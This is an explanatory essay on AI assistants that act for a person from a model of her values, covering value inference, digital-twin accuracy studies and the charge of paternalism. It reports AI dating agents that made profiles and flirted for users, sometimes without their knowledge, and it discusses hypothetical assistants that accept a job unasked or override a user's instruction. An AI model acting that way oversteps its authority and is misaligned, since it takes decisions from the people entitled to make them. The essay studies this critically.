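# AI that decides for a person from a model of their values, and the charge of paternalism

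## What it means to decide for someone from a model of their values

An AI system can learn from a person's words and past choices what that person would probably want, and then act on that prediction without asking. People do something similar for spouses, patients and friends. Software can do it with far more data, for millions of people at once, and often for people who are able to answer for themselves.

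Suppose Ana, a competent adult, has an AI assistant that holds ten years of her messages and purchases. A company in another city has offered her a job and wants an answer tonight. Ana is at home with her phone beside her, so the assistant could ask her what to say. It could also recommend an answer and let her reply, reply for her and tell her what it did, or reply without telling her. In the last case, she would learn of an acceptance only when the contract arrived, and if the assistant declined, she might think the company had withdrawn the offer.

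Suppose the AI correctly predicts the reply Ana would have sent, and sends it. She gets the outcome she wanted, but she didn't make the decision about where she will live. Much of the dispute is about how much that matters when the outcome is the one she wanted.

### Values, preferences and models

A preference is a person's ranking of one option over another in a given choice. For example, Ana prefers a job she has been offered to her present one. A value is something a person considers worth wanting or doing and would cite as a reason, and it lasts longer than a single preference. If Ana prefers the new job because she would get to train younger colleagues, then teaching is the value. If she learned that the job involved no teaching, she would no longer prefer it, but she would still value teaching.

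Some researchers define values more narrowly. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines them as "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental". On that definition, a higher salary is not among Ana's values if she wants it only to pay for her mother's care. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are good evidence of those things, but satisfying them is a poor goal in itself for an assistant.

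A value model is a representation built from data about a person and used to predict what she would choose or endorse. A table of scores, a paragraph of text, or a language model instructed to answer as she would can each be a value model if someone uses it this way.

### Four steps, and where Ana can take part

The AI gets from Ana's data to a sent reply in four steps: it gathers evidence, infers her values, predicts her choice, and acts. The person can participate by supplying the evidence, checking the model, authorising its use, or making the choice.

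At the first step the assistant collects messages, receipts and calendar entries. Ana can take part by answering questions about what a good job would look like, or by telling the assistant to disregard the year she was ill. Having written the old messages is a much weaker form of participation, because she wrote them to other people for other purposes and never offered them as testimony about whether to move. They may also be the wrong sort of evidence. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on portable personal memory, criticises personalisation for relying on short-term behavioural signals that fail to represent people's authentic goals and long-term intent. The workshop was arguing for a new technical standard and had a reason to stress this gap, but it is easy to see in Ana's case, where her purchases are very little help in judging whether she would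 leave her mother's city.

The second step is to infer the value model from the evidence. Four years ago, say, Ana turned down a post elsewhere. She may have wanted to stay near her mother, distrusted that particular firm, or been exhausted that spring. Each explanation fits the record, but they point to different answers tonight. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) note more generally that choosing career over relationships looks the same in the data whether the motive is ambition or social pressure. They warn that an assistant that maximises whatever the user expresses will reinforce passing impulses, while one that looks for the user's "true" values may project arbitrary interpretations onto her behaviour. They propose a value model that the user can inspect and contest. If Ana reads that she "puts family before career", she can object that this was true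 only while her father was dying. Edelman and colleagues admit that such structured models are still mostly theoretical.

Next, the assistant applies the model to the options and makes a prediction, such as an 80 per cent chance that Ana would accept the job. Ana can take part at this step by seeing the prediction and rejecting it before the assistant acts. Checking the prediction is different from checking the model, because either can be wrong when the other is right. The assistant might understand what Ana cares about very well but misread the job description. It might also have a bad model and still correctly predict that she would accept, if her reason is a new partner who isn't in her data.

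The last step is to act. Ana can make the choice herself or authorise the assistant to make it, either for this offer or for a whole class of decisions. The three options differ only at this step. If the assistant recommends, Ana still makes the choice. If it acts and reports, it makes the choice but she has a chance to object. If it acts silently, she doesn't get that chance. Objecting after the fact helps much more when the assistant has ordered the wrong coffee than when it has sent her resignation letter.

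So whether the person participated rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Ana might have answered all the assistant's questions, corrected its model of her and approved the model's use for work correspondence, but not made tonight's choice herself. Or she might have done none of these things.

### Four things that look similar

Advice can draw on the same model. The assistant tells Ana that she would probably be happier in the new job and reminds her of what she wrote about teaching last winter. She thinks about it and replies herself. The assistant has completed three of the steps and left her the fourth. In practice, the boundary between advising and deciding can blur. A message reading "I will accept at 11.55 unless you stop me" looks like advice, but if Ana falls asleep, the assistant decides for her.

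Carrying out an instruction is different because the person has already made the value judgement. Ana says, "Accept if they let me start in March." The assistant finds a March start date in the contract and accepts. If she instead says, "Do whatever I would want," she leaves the choice to the assistant, which then decides from a model of her values with her permission.

Deciding from someone's best interests sets a different standard for a correct answer than deciding from their values. Suppose the new job involves night shifts, and Ana has a weak heart. She has known this for years and has always put interesting work first. An assistant that serves her best interests might decline the job. An assistant that decides from her values would accept it, even while predicting that it will harm her. The two approaches agree for people who care most about their own welfare, which is probably why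 they are easy to confuse.

Deciding for someone from a model of her values bypasses her judgement, whereas manipulation influences her judgement and leaves the final choice formally hers. For example, the assistant might bury an email from Ana's sister, fill her feed with flattering articles about the new city, and wait for Ana to accept the offer herself. The two practices can affect each other, though. Edelman and colleagues note that after long dialogues with an AI system, it becomes hard to separate the preferences a user would have reported unprompted from suggestions the user merely accepted. Ten years of Ana's data may therefore reflect a fair amount of her assistant's influence.

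### Where the idea comes from

One source of this idea is medical law. When a patient can no longer decide, many legal systems direct whoever decides for her to choose as she would have chosen, a rule lawyers call substituted judgment. Unlike that patient, Ana can still decide.

Economists often infer people's preferences from their behaviour and count a satisfied preference as a benefit. AI researchers later adopted the first of these practices and automated it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes behaviour and infers a reward function, a rule for scoring outcomes, that would explain it, so a programmer doesn't have to write down the goal. Some researchers have proposed assistants that watch people, infer their goals, and help achieve them.

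*The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, gives the warmest version of this proposal. According to the essay, caring about someone consists of mentally simulating them and taking pleasure in the simulated person getting what they want. The writer has no interest in ball-jointed dolls but is glad when a friend who collects them finds a new one. The essay argues that an AI already needs to simulate people to follow instructions well, so making it kind might require only one more component, which would value what the simulated person wants. The hypothesis comes from introspection, and the essay offers no experiment to support it. The essay also concedes that people who care about each other often mispredict what the other wants. The motive it describes is a desire to see people's preferences satisfied in the way they themselves would like, and some people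 would surely like to be asked.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Iason Gabriel, 2020) sets out the alternatives by separating six things that an AI agent might align with. The assistant's answer to Ana's offer can change depending on which one it aligns with.

| Target | What the agent does | What might follow for Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do, taken literally | She typed "clear my inbox tonight", so it sends the company a polite refusal and archives the thread |
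| Expressed intentions | What she meant by the instruction | It clears the newsletters and leaves the offer for her |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows that she prefers | It declines, since she has turned down a move before |
| Informed preferences | What she would want if she were rational and informed | It accepts, since her present employer is about to close her department |
| Well-being | What is objectively best for her | It declines, because of the night shifts |
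| Values | What it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines this | It declines, because she believes that she owes her team a finished project |

Gabriel criticizes each entry on the list in turn. An AI that follows instructions literally gives people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas. Following their intentions is better, but intentions can be misinformed, and a very fast system may have to act in situations where its user has formed none.

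Revealed preferences supply an answer in those situations, but any record of behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions, a problem known as degeneracy. (A function that scores every outcome the same fits any behaviour.) Choosing among these functions requires assumptions about how rational the person is, and the record covers only the kinds of choice she has faced. People also choose things that harm them, and they learn to want less when they have had little. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that clicking on a link may neither benefit a person nor reflect anything she values.

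Using informed preferences removes some of these errors, but it requires correcting the observed preferences, and the data alone cannot determine how to correct them. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is the best-known attempt to extend the idea of informed preferences to humanity as a whole.) A rational, well-informed person can also still want to hurt herself or somebody else. Aiming for well-being addresses self-harm but does not establish what anyone is entitled to, since stealing might also be in Ana's interest. Gabriel favours principles that combine several of the targets, and most of the rest of his argument is about how a society with many moralities could choose such principles fairly.

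Deciding from a value model does not fit any single row. It usually starts from the evidence in the third row and aims at something like the fourth, or at the sixth as the individual defines it. "Value" is also broader here than in Gabriel's last row, where it concerns what is morally right. Ana's wish to live by the sea is a value if she would cite it as a reason for how she lives, even though it is not a moral one.

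The list distinguishes an assistant's possible aims but doesn't specify how much the person decides for herself. An assistant could pursue Ana's informed preferences by explaining the facts and waiting for her answer, or by sending the email without asking her.

### Agents that already act from a profile

In September 2026 Meta released Muse, a personal agent that can use a browser, fill in forms and negotiate for its user. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), the agent remembers what matters to a person, makes suggestions unprompted, and acts on details the person mentioned only once. It can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a grocery list, and take account of friends' dietary restrictions before sending dinner invitations. The Hindustan Times' *AI-powered personal assistants could reshape the digital economy* cites a count of more than 10 million downloads in a little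 over a month.

Meta also says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase, keeps a full record of what it has done and plans to do, and will forget particular things on request. If Muse works as Meta describes, it would ask Ana before answering her offer. This safeguard shows that the designers saw a need for the user to participate at the last step. Smaller decisions may be harder. Global News' *Meta's AI agent Muse is stirring growing privacy fears. What to know* (2026) reports that shares in the gym chain Planet Fitness fell after the launch, amid fears that the agent would cancel unused memberships on its own. An unused membership illustrates the wider problem. The member's behaviour shows that she does not go to the gym, but she may be paying because she wants to become someone who does.

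Google's agent, Gemini Spark, draws on the user's connected apps, chats and location, and Google designed it to ask for confirmation before it sends messages or buys things. But Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, she may be unable to stop an unintended action. In that case, she has participated only by giving permission earlier, perhaps weeks before.

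A case closer to silent action occurred in February 2026 on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where AI agents look for matches on people's behalf. The agents ran on OpenClaw, a tool that lets an AI system carry out tasks. One agent advertised Jack Luo, a computer science student, as someone who would build a date a piece of software because they had mentioned a problem, then take them out at midnight to see the city lights. This two-line description was a model of his values, published to strangers. Agents on the site flirted for people "sometimes without their knowledge", according to The Star's *Hot bots* (2026). The OECD's incident entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), repeats the charge, but its summary is machine-written and relies on press coverage, so it adds little independent confirmation. Neither account establishes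 how often this happened. Still, choosing whom to court is much closer to Ana's decision than writing a grocery list is.

If Ana's assistant had answered the company without asking her, she could object on three separate grounds. First, the prediction might be wrong, and she would have given a different answer. Second, even if the prediction is correct, acting on it might be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with her choice for her own sake and without her consent. Third, the value behind the prediction might not be her own, but might have come from her family, an old habit, or ten years of the assistant's suggestions.

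## How an AI models one person's values, and how accurate the models are

Ana's assistant has to use ten years of her data to make a guess about one job offer. An engineer can build it in two main ways. It can calculate which values would best explain her past choices, or it can give a language model a description of her and have the model answer as she would. The calculation is the older method, and anyone can inspect its assumptions. A language model is far easier to apply to a person's whole life, and most recent accuracy studies test that method.

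### Working backwards from choices

Suppose the assistant considers only two descriptions of Ana: she puts family time first, or she puts salary first. It has no reason to favour either, so it gives each a prior probability of 0.5. It then finds in her records that she has chosen between shorter hours and higher pay three times. She chose shorter hours twice and higher pay once.

To learn anything from this, the assistant needs to know how each sort of person would behave. Say that someone who puts family time first picks the shorter hours with probability 0.8, and someone who puts salary first picks them with probability 0.3. Bayes' rule then gives the updated, or posterior, probability of each description:

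P(value | choices) = P(choices | value) × P(value) / P(choices)

For each possible description of the person's values, the AI multiplies the prior probability by the probability of the observed choices if that description were true, then divides by the sum of these products for all the descriptions.

- Family time first: 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.064
- Salary first: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.0315
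- Posterior for family time first: 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.0315) ≈ 0.67

After the two choices of shorter hours alone, the posterior would have been 0.88, and the one choice of money lowers it to 0.67. The assistant uses this belief about her values to predict her next choice. The probability that she takes the shorter hours next time is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3, or about 0.64.

The figures 0.8 and 0.3 have to come from somewhere. Researchers usually assume that people choose noisily: the better an option is for a person with a given value, the more likely she is to pick it, but she doesn't always pick the best one. The standard formula comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's physics of gases:

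P(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

Here U(a) is how good option a is for someone with the value in question, the sum runs over all the options, and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. She chooses at random if β is zero and almost never makes a mistake if it is very large. With β set to 1, the probability that she chooses the shorter hours is 0.8 when they are 1.39 units better than the money, and 0.3 when they are 0.85 units worse.

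The answer depends on these assumptions. If the assistant assumes Ana chooses more reliably and sets β to 2, the same three choices give a posterior of 0.72. If it starts with a prior of only 0.2 for family time, perhaps because most people in her profession put salary first, it ends at 0.34 and chooses the money. More choices would reduce the influence of the prior, but most people decide whether to move city only a handful of times. Even unlimited data would not remove all the uncertainty, because of the degeneracy that Gabriel describes.

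The calculation also leaves out what Ana believed when she chose. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), de Font-Reaulx describes Ben, who takes a can of anchovies off a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. A method called Bayesian theory of mind assigns probabilities to such combinations of beliefs and values. If the system already has evidence that Ben hates anchovies, it will infer that he probably misread the label.

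Most of what people care about never shows up in their choices. De Font-Reaulx, for example, values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never faced a choice that would show this. He proposes that an AI could infer such values from a person's other values. Miriam, for instance, gets a flu jab because she thinks it will help her avoid flu. In his formula, the value of an outcome to a person is its worth in itself plus the difference she expects it to make to other outcomes she values. Suppose Miriam counts having flu as −100 and not having it as 0, and thinks the jab cuts her risk from 15 per cent to 5 per cent. If she gets nothing else from the jab, it is worth 10 to her, because her expected loss falls from 15 to 5. It would be worth nothing to her if she thought it didn't work.

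This way of representing values records a person's reasons. An ordinary utility function, which only scores outcomes, can record that Miriam likes being vaccinated and likes being free of flu, but not that she wants the vaccine because it helps her avoid flu. An assistant with a record that Ana visits her mother on weekends could predict that she would dislike a job with weekend shifts, even with no example of her turning one down.

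De Font-Reaulx offers a philosophical argument and doesn't test the method on anyone. His best examples are easy ones, because nearly everybody wants to avoid scorpions and flu. Whether Ana would give up her visits in order to teach depends on how much she values each, and an error in the assistant's estimate of that will carry over into everything it infers from the estimate.

His argument does give a reason to be careful with the main alternative, predicting a person's choices statistically from what similar people do. He grants that this works well for recommending music, but expects it to work badly for choices that depend on the details of one person's life and for unprecedented situations. A language model has learned a great deal about how people in general answer questions, so it should do well on familiar questions and worse on personal or unfamiliar ones. The experiments support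 this fairly well.

### Giving a language model a person to imitate

Researchers use the term "digital twin" for a language model set up to answer as one particular person. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, made twins of 1,052 American adults from interviews. An AI interviewer spent about two hours with each person, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked for their life story and their views on subjects such as policing. The transcripts averaged about 6,500 words. To get a twin's answer to a new question, the researchers put the person's whole transcript into the model's prompt and told the model to imitate that person.

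The model can sometimes find an answer in the transcript, but in other cases it has to combine what the person said with general knowledge. For example, if someone mentions being enrolled at college, the model can infer that she probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. The researchers estimate that the interviews contain the answer to about one survey question in ten and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For the remaining questions, the model has to rely mostly on what similar people tend to say.

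An interview is the best of these sources for values because it lets a person choose what to stress and explain why. It is less useful for topics that never came up. Park and colleagues remark that an interview about fashion would be a poor guide to someone's exercise habits. Their co-author Michael Bernstein told Scientific American, in *Can a Generative AI Agent Accurately Mimic My Personality*, that a two-hour interview doesn't capture a person "in anything near your entirety", though it seems to give some sense of the person's attitudes.

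Survey answers in the prompt are cheaper to collect than interviews and cover many topics quickly. They predict other survey answers well, partly because the questions are similar. When Park and colleagues compared the two sources, surveys did better on attitudes, while interviews did better on work, religion, class and well-being. But survey answers rarely include reasons. Ana might strongly agree that family is important because she adores her mother or because she feels guilty about her, and these reasons could lead to different answers to the job offer.

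An engineer could also fine-tune a model on Ana's writing, which means training it further on that text. The model should pick up her vocabulary, her jokes and the subjects she keeps returning to. It would also pick up the politeness of her work emails, and it would miss whatever she never wrote down because everyone around her already knew it. A model can sound like Ana without deciding as she would. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), Zhang and Ma had digital twins write free text in English and Chinese. Twins given richer information about a person came closer to the content of what that person wrote, but differences in language and individual detail remained.

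Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the pooled survey responses of all their participants. On personality questions, it did about as well as a stronger model given the same information in its prompt. But in games played for real money, it gave the same answer for nearly everyone.

### What 85 per cent means

Park and colleagues tested their twins on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of people's attitudes and circumstances. In the 2024 version of the study, the twins picked the same answer as their human counterparts 68.85 per cent of the time. The researchers also had the participants take the survey again two weeks later, and the participants matched their own earlier answers 81.25 per cent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, the normalised accuracy:

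normalised accuracy = raw accuracy / test-retest consistency

The model's accuracy is divided by the person's own consistency because people don't always repeat their answers, and it seems unfair to expect a model to predict Ana's answer more reliably than she repeats it. The model was wrong on almost one question in three, so its normalised accuracy of 0.85 is not the share of questions it got right.

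A model's normalised accuracy can exceed 1.0. Suppose Ana's settled answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, but on any given day she has a 10 per cent chance of ticking no by accident. Her answers on two different days will match 82 per cent of the time. A model that always predicts yes will match her answer on a given day 90 per cent of the time, and dividing 90 by 82 gives a normalised accuracy of 1.10. The score exceeds 1.0 because Ana's accidental answers lower her own consistency more than they lower the model's accuracy.

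In a 2026 revision, Park and colleagues reran the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and removed 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview. They also reported the accuracy of a predictor that gives everyone the most common answer. The right-hand column below shows each average divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Same answer as the person | Divided by 79.5% |
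|---|---|---|
| Commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The top row is the most useful for judging the rest, because it shows that a predictor that knows nothing about Ana gets a normalised accuracy of 0.75. Giving the model her age, sex, race and politics adds about one point to the raw score. The interview adds ten points, and the interview and survey together add 13.5, which is about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency. The twins do capture real information about individuals, but much less than a score of 0.92 suggests.

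Peng, Gui and colleagues, whose own study comes next, complained that outsiders could not examine the original data or tell how closely the interviews matched the test questions. The revision partly addresses these complaints. The researchers checked all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for overlap, and academics can now apply for the anonymised survey responses, though not for the interviews. Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behaviour, so independent tests matter more than usual. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) adds that the score measures recorded answers to questionnaires and tasks, so it does not show that a twin could pass for the person with someone who knows her well, or keep doing so over a long period.

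### The same people, with new questions

Olivier Toubia and colleagues built Twin-2K-500, a public data set for making twins from surveys. It holds the answers of 2,058 US respondents to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, money and other topics. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) report in *Synthetic Personalities* that twins made from it scored about 0.72 on questions held back from the model, or 0.88 after normalisation. That looks slightly better than the result from interviews, but Toubia and colleagues did not compare the twins with a model given only demographic facts.

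Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made that comparison with a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same respondents back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies had 164 outcomes, including whether people would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Many of the questions were new, so the model could not have been trained on them.

They measured accuracy by how close the twin's answer came to the person's, relative to the length of the scale. If Ana answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin is off by one step out of six and scores 0.833. They also calculated, for each outcome, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins' answers rose and fell from person to person exactly in line with the real ones, and 0 would mean no such relationship.

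| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (the bare model's answers) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629 for accuracy, because near misses earn partial credit and a guess on a seven-point scale is seldom off by the full six steps. A model given no information about the person scores 0.734. Adding 500 answers about the person raises this by 0.014, which is not significantly better than adding 14 demographic facts. The 500 answers help more with telling people apart, raising the correlation from 0.145 to 0.197. That is still weak, and Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence.

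Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and several other models, including a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data. The best average correlation was 0.232, so the choice of model doesn't explain the low correlation.

### Why both results can be right

Park and colleagues reported a normalised accuracy of 85 per cent, while Peng and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.20. The results differ partly because Park's team used a familiar survey and Peng's used many new studies. Park's team also divided their score by test-retest consistency, which raised it, and Peng's team did not. The most important difference is that a model can improve its accuracy, but not its correlation, by predicting what most people think.

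Suppose 800 people out of 1,000 prefer A to B. A model that always answers A is right 80 per cent of the time, but it is wrong about all 200 people who prefer B, however many times they are asked. If people repeat their own answers 90 per cent of the time, the model's normalised accuracy is 0.89 (0.80 divided by 0.90), even though it has learned nothing about any individual. Its answers never vary, so they can't correlate with people's real answers.

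The average therefore doesn't show what someone like Ana prefers. The model gets her wrong every time if she is one of the 200, and is right only by luck if she is one of the 800. An assistant that reports an 80 per cent chance that she prefers A may seem to be describing her when it is only reporting the share of the population that prefers A.

A model can also get better at ranking people without getting much closer to each person's actual answers. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A twin based on demographics answers 3 for both, while a twin with fuller information answers 3 and 5. Both twins are off by one point each time, but only the fuller twin ranks one person above the other correctly. Something close to this happened in one of their studies, where the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555 while accuracy rose only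 from 0.892 to 0.907.

Two correlations may measure different things. Park and colleagues originally calculated theirs across all the questions for one person, whereas Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across all the people for one question. If a hundred people rated clean drinking water and parking fines out of ten, nearly everyone would give the water 9 or 10 and the fines 1 or 2. A twin that answered 10 and 1 for everybody would correlate almost perfectly with each person across the two questions, but not at all across people on either question. Only the correlation across people shows whether a twin can predict that one person differs from others.

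Zhang and Ma found the same pattern when they ran six newer models on 17 tasks from Twin-2K-500. Accuracy was between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent. Correlations across people on single questions were mostly below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across each person's whole set of answers were medium to large.

### Whom the models get wrong

Models tend to make more errors about people who are unlike the average. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people, about 870 words per person, and had the models fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. They then compared the results with the people's real scores on five traits, each measured from 1 to 5.

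GPT-4's average error on openness to new experience was 0.50, compared with 0.68 for a baseline that gave each person a score drawn at random from a large population. That baseline is easy to beat, though, and two much smaller models that used none of the posts had an error of only 0.47. GPT-4's error also varied with people's real scores. It was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the least open quarter. Most people in the sample scored high on openness, so a model that tends to describe everyone as open-minded would look accurate on average. It would do badly for someone who likes things to stay as they are, which matters for Ana because one of her options is to stay put.

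Adding more posts did not reliably help. The models in this study were old or small, so the exact figures are weak evidence about today's best systems. The method is still good because it checks whether a model does better than guessing, and whether it also does so for unusual people.

Peng and colleagues describe five distortions in the twins. The twins varied less than the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and their answers were closer to the bare model's than to those of the people they represented. They leaned towards demographic stereotypes. *Mitigating identity essentialism in LLM agents with longitudinal life trajectories* (2026) likewise argues that demographic labels can lead models to treat a group's average as a trait of each member. The twins were also more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate politics and religious habits.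 Their opinions were skewed, with more trust in other people and more comfort with algorithms in hiring than the real respondents had. Finally, the twins were too rational and too well informed.

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Two sets of answers from the same language model will resemble each other for reasons unrelated to stereotypes, while human answers include slips and effects of mood that no model could predict. A digital twin's answers could therefore be closer to another twin's than to those of the person it models, and still reflect a good deal about her.

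Park and colleagues checked for the same distortions in their 2026 revision, using Claude Opus 5.5. With only demographic facts, the simulation agreed with a generic simulation 75 per cent of the time and with the real person 61 per cent, much as Peng and colleagues would have predicted. With the interview and survey answers, it agreed with the person more often (73 per cent) than with the generic simulation (64 per cent). The extra information also reduced the gaps in accuracy by education and income, though the gap by religious attendance grew. Across eight measures of distortion, the extra information closed about half of the typical gap between the demographic simulation and real people.

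So a twin with a strong model and good information can be more than a stereotype. But this comparison used the General Social Survey, and the twins' information included the person's answers to other questions from the same survey. The comparison doesn't show how well the newer model would do on 19 studies full of unfamiliar questions.

### How much information a twin needs

Kinzinger and Hartmann tested twins built from data collected for other purposes. They took 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, which has surveyed the same people for decades, and predicted their answers to 183 questions held back from the models. The best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and the best average correlation across people was 0.590, about three times the correlation Peng and colleagues found.

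The likely reason is that the panel's questions about a person's life overlap. They cover employment, family, household equipment and how people spend their time, so a held-back answer about working hours may follow from other answers about the person's job. This is useful for a company that wants to fill gaps in its customer records, but less encouraging for Ana's assistant, because her old records contain nothing close to the question of a new job in a new city.

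Beyond a certain point, more information helps only a little. Kinzinger and Hartmann ranked the panel's questions by how informative they were and found that the top three-quarters gave nearly all the benefit. When Park and colleagues deleted 80 per cent of each interview at random, accuracy on the General Social Survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. Zhang and Ma found that a selection of answers relevant to personality predicted it almost as well as all the data they had.

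The relevance of the information seems to matter more than the amount. Ten years of receipts may be less useful than half an hour of Ana talking about why she took her present job. The format also matters. In the German study, the models did better with a person's raw questions and answers than with a written summary of her, perhaps because a summary drops the odd details that distinguish her from other people.

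### What people say and what they do

The two-hour interviews improved predictions of attitudes and personality but not of behaviour that cost people money. Park and colleagues had their participants play five economic games for real stakes, including one in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the interview-based twins missed people's choices by 0.28 on average. Twins built from demographic facts alone missed by 0.27, and predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28. The participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Twins built from both interviews and surveys tracked the differences between players less closely than the demographic twins did.

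Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people understand themselves but not how they act when money or reputation is at stake. The twins also played too much like the calculating, self-interested agents in economics textbooks. Both problems matter for a job offer. Ana might sincerely tell an interviewer that salary means little to her, then find that it matters more to her when she sees the amount offered.

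Zhang and Ma found similar trouble with ordinary human errors. They looked for 16 known effects on judgement that had appeared in the Twin-2K-500 respondents, and the models reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one task, people's estimates of the number of African countries shift with a number they have just seen. One model's twins simply gave the correct figure, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases. In another, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine in a scenario where it carries a risk of its own, whereas the twins of the five models with reported figures refused between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent of the time. (These were survey scenarios, and researchers have tested predictions of patients' real treatment choices separately.)

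Ana's reluctance to cause harm by acting might be a mistake that an assistant should perhaps not copy, or it might be a considered part of how she lives. If it is considered, a twin that removes it has replaced her judgement with a more consistent one. The accuracy figures don't show whether the twin corrected a mistake or misunderstood her, since both count as a wrong prediction.

The twins also made poor use of information about time. Zhang and Ma used surveys that followed people through the COVID-19 pandemic, and told the models the date and what was happening then. The models usually recognised the information, but their predictions hardly improved. One model's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever the researchers told it about the date or events. Ana's records span ten years, during which her father died and she changed jobs. An assistant that treats all those records alike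 may predict a choice she would have made years ago but would not make now.

Park and colleagues propose adding observed behaviour to what people report about themselves. They cite earlier work in which a model was given a record of a person's everyday computer use, collected with consent. The model predicted the person's later behaviour accurately and gave realistic estimates of its confidence. A record of how Ana spends her Sundays might well correct what she told an interviewer about her family, but the assistant would still have to work out why she spends them that way.

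## When acting on someone's own values is paternalistic

People usually think of paternalism as imposing one's own idea of the good on someone else. A government makes motorcyclists wear helmets even if they would rather ride without them, or a doctor keeps a diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress. But Ana's assistant is trying to get her what she wants by her own standards, so it isn't obvious why anyone would call it paternalistic.

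Philosophers define paternalism in several ways. Their definitions agree about most ordinary cases but not about all of Ana's, and small changes in what the assistant does can change the answer too. In each of these versions, the company wants a reply tonight and Ana is at home with her phone:

- Ana tells the assistant to accept. It declines, because the job involves night shifts and it ranks her heart above her career.
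- Ana tells the assistant to accept. It declines, because she has said for years that she would never leave her mother's city.
- Ana hasn't said anything about the offer. The assistant predicts that she would accept, and accepts without asking.
- The assistant does the same, but in January Ana told it to answer her work messages as she would.

This section assumes that the assistant always acts for Ana's sake. If it accepted because the company was paying the assistant's maker a commission, she would have a different complaint.

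### What makes an act paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, gives three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another if

- what he does, or fails to do, interferes with her liberty or autonomy;
- he does it without her consent; and
- he does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her "interests, values, or good".

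The last condition covers the puzzling case because it is met whether the assistant is promoting Ana's welfare or her values. An assistant that declines the job to protect her heart is promoting her welfare, and one that accepts it because she loves teaching is promoting her values.

The condition about consent is also broader than it looks. Dworkin distinguishes acting without someone's consent from acting against it. A person who doesn't know what is happening has neither agreed nor refused, which is Ana's position when the assistant accepts unasked. (The entry opens with a narrower description of paternalism, as interference against a person's will. An acceptance that matches what Ana wants might escape that one.)

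It is harder to settle whether the assistant interferes with Ana's autonomy, which Dworkin calls the trickiest of his conditions. He describes a father who doubts one child's financial sense and so leaves the money to another child to use in the first one's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to see any interference. Ana does have a claim to make her own reply, because the company addressed its offer to her. Once the assistant has accepted, she can refuse only by backing out of an agreement she never made. The assistant has also kept the offer from her, and Dworkin counts withholding information that a person has a right to as a clear case of interference. Accepting without asking her therefore probably meets all three conditions, though that leaves open whether it is still wrong when the prediction is perfect.

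This third version is an example of paternalistic value satisfaction, which means bringing about what a person's values favour, for her sake, without her taking part in the decision.

*Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi 2016) discusses two other philosophers, Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, who put more weight on the paternalist's attitude. On Shiffrin's account, a paternalist substitutes either her own judgment or her own agency for someone else's, in matters properly under that person's control, because she regards her own as better. When the assistant accepts the job unasked, its judgment about the job may be identical to Ana's, but it has still decided in her place.

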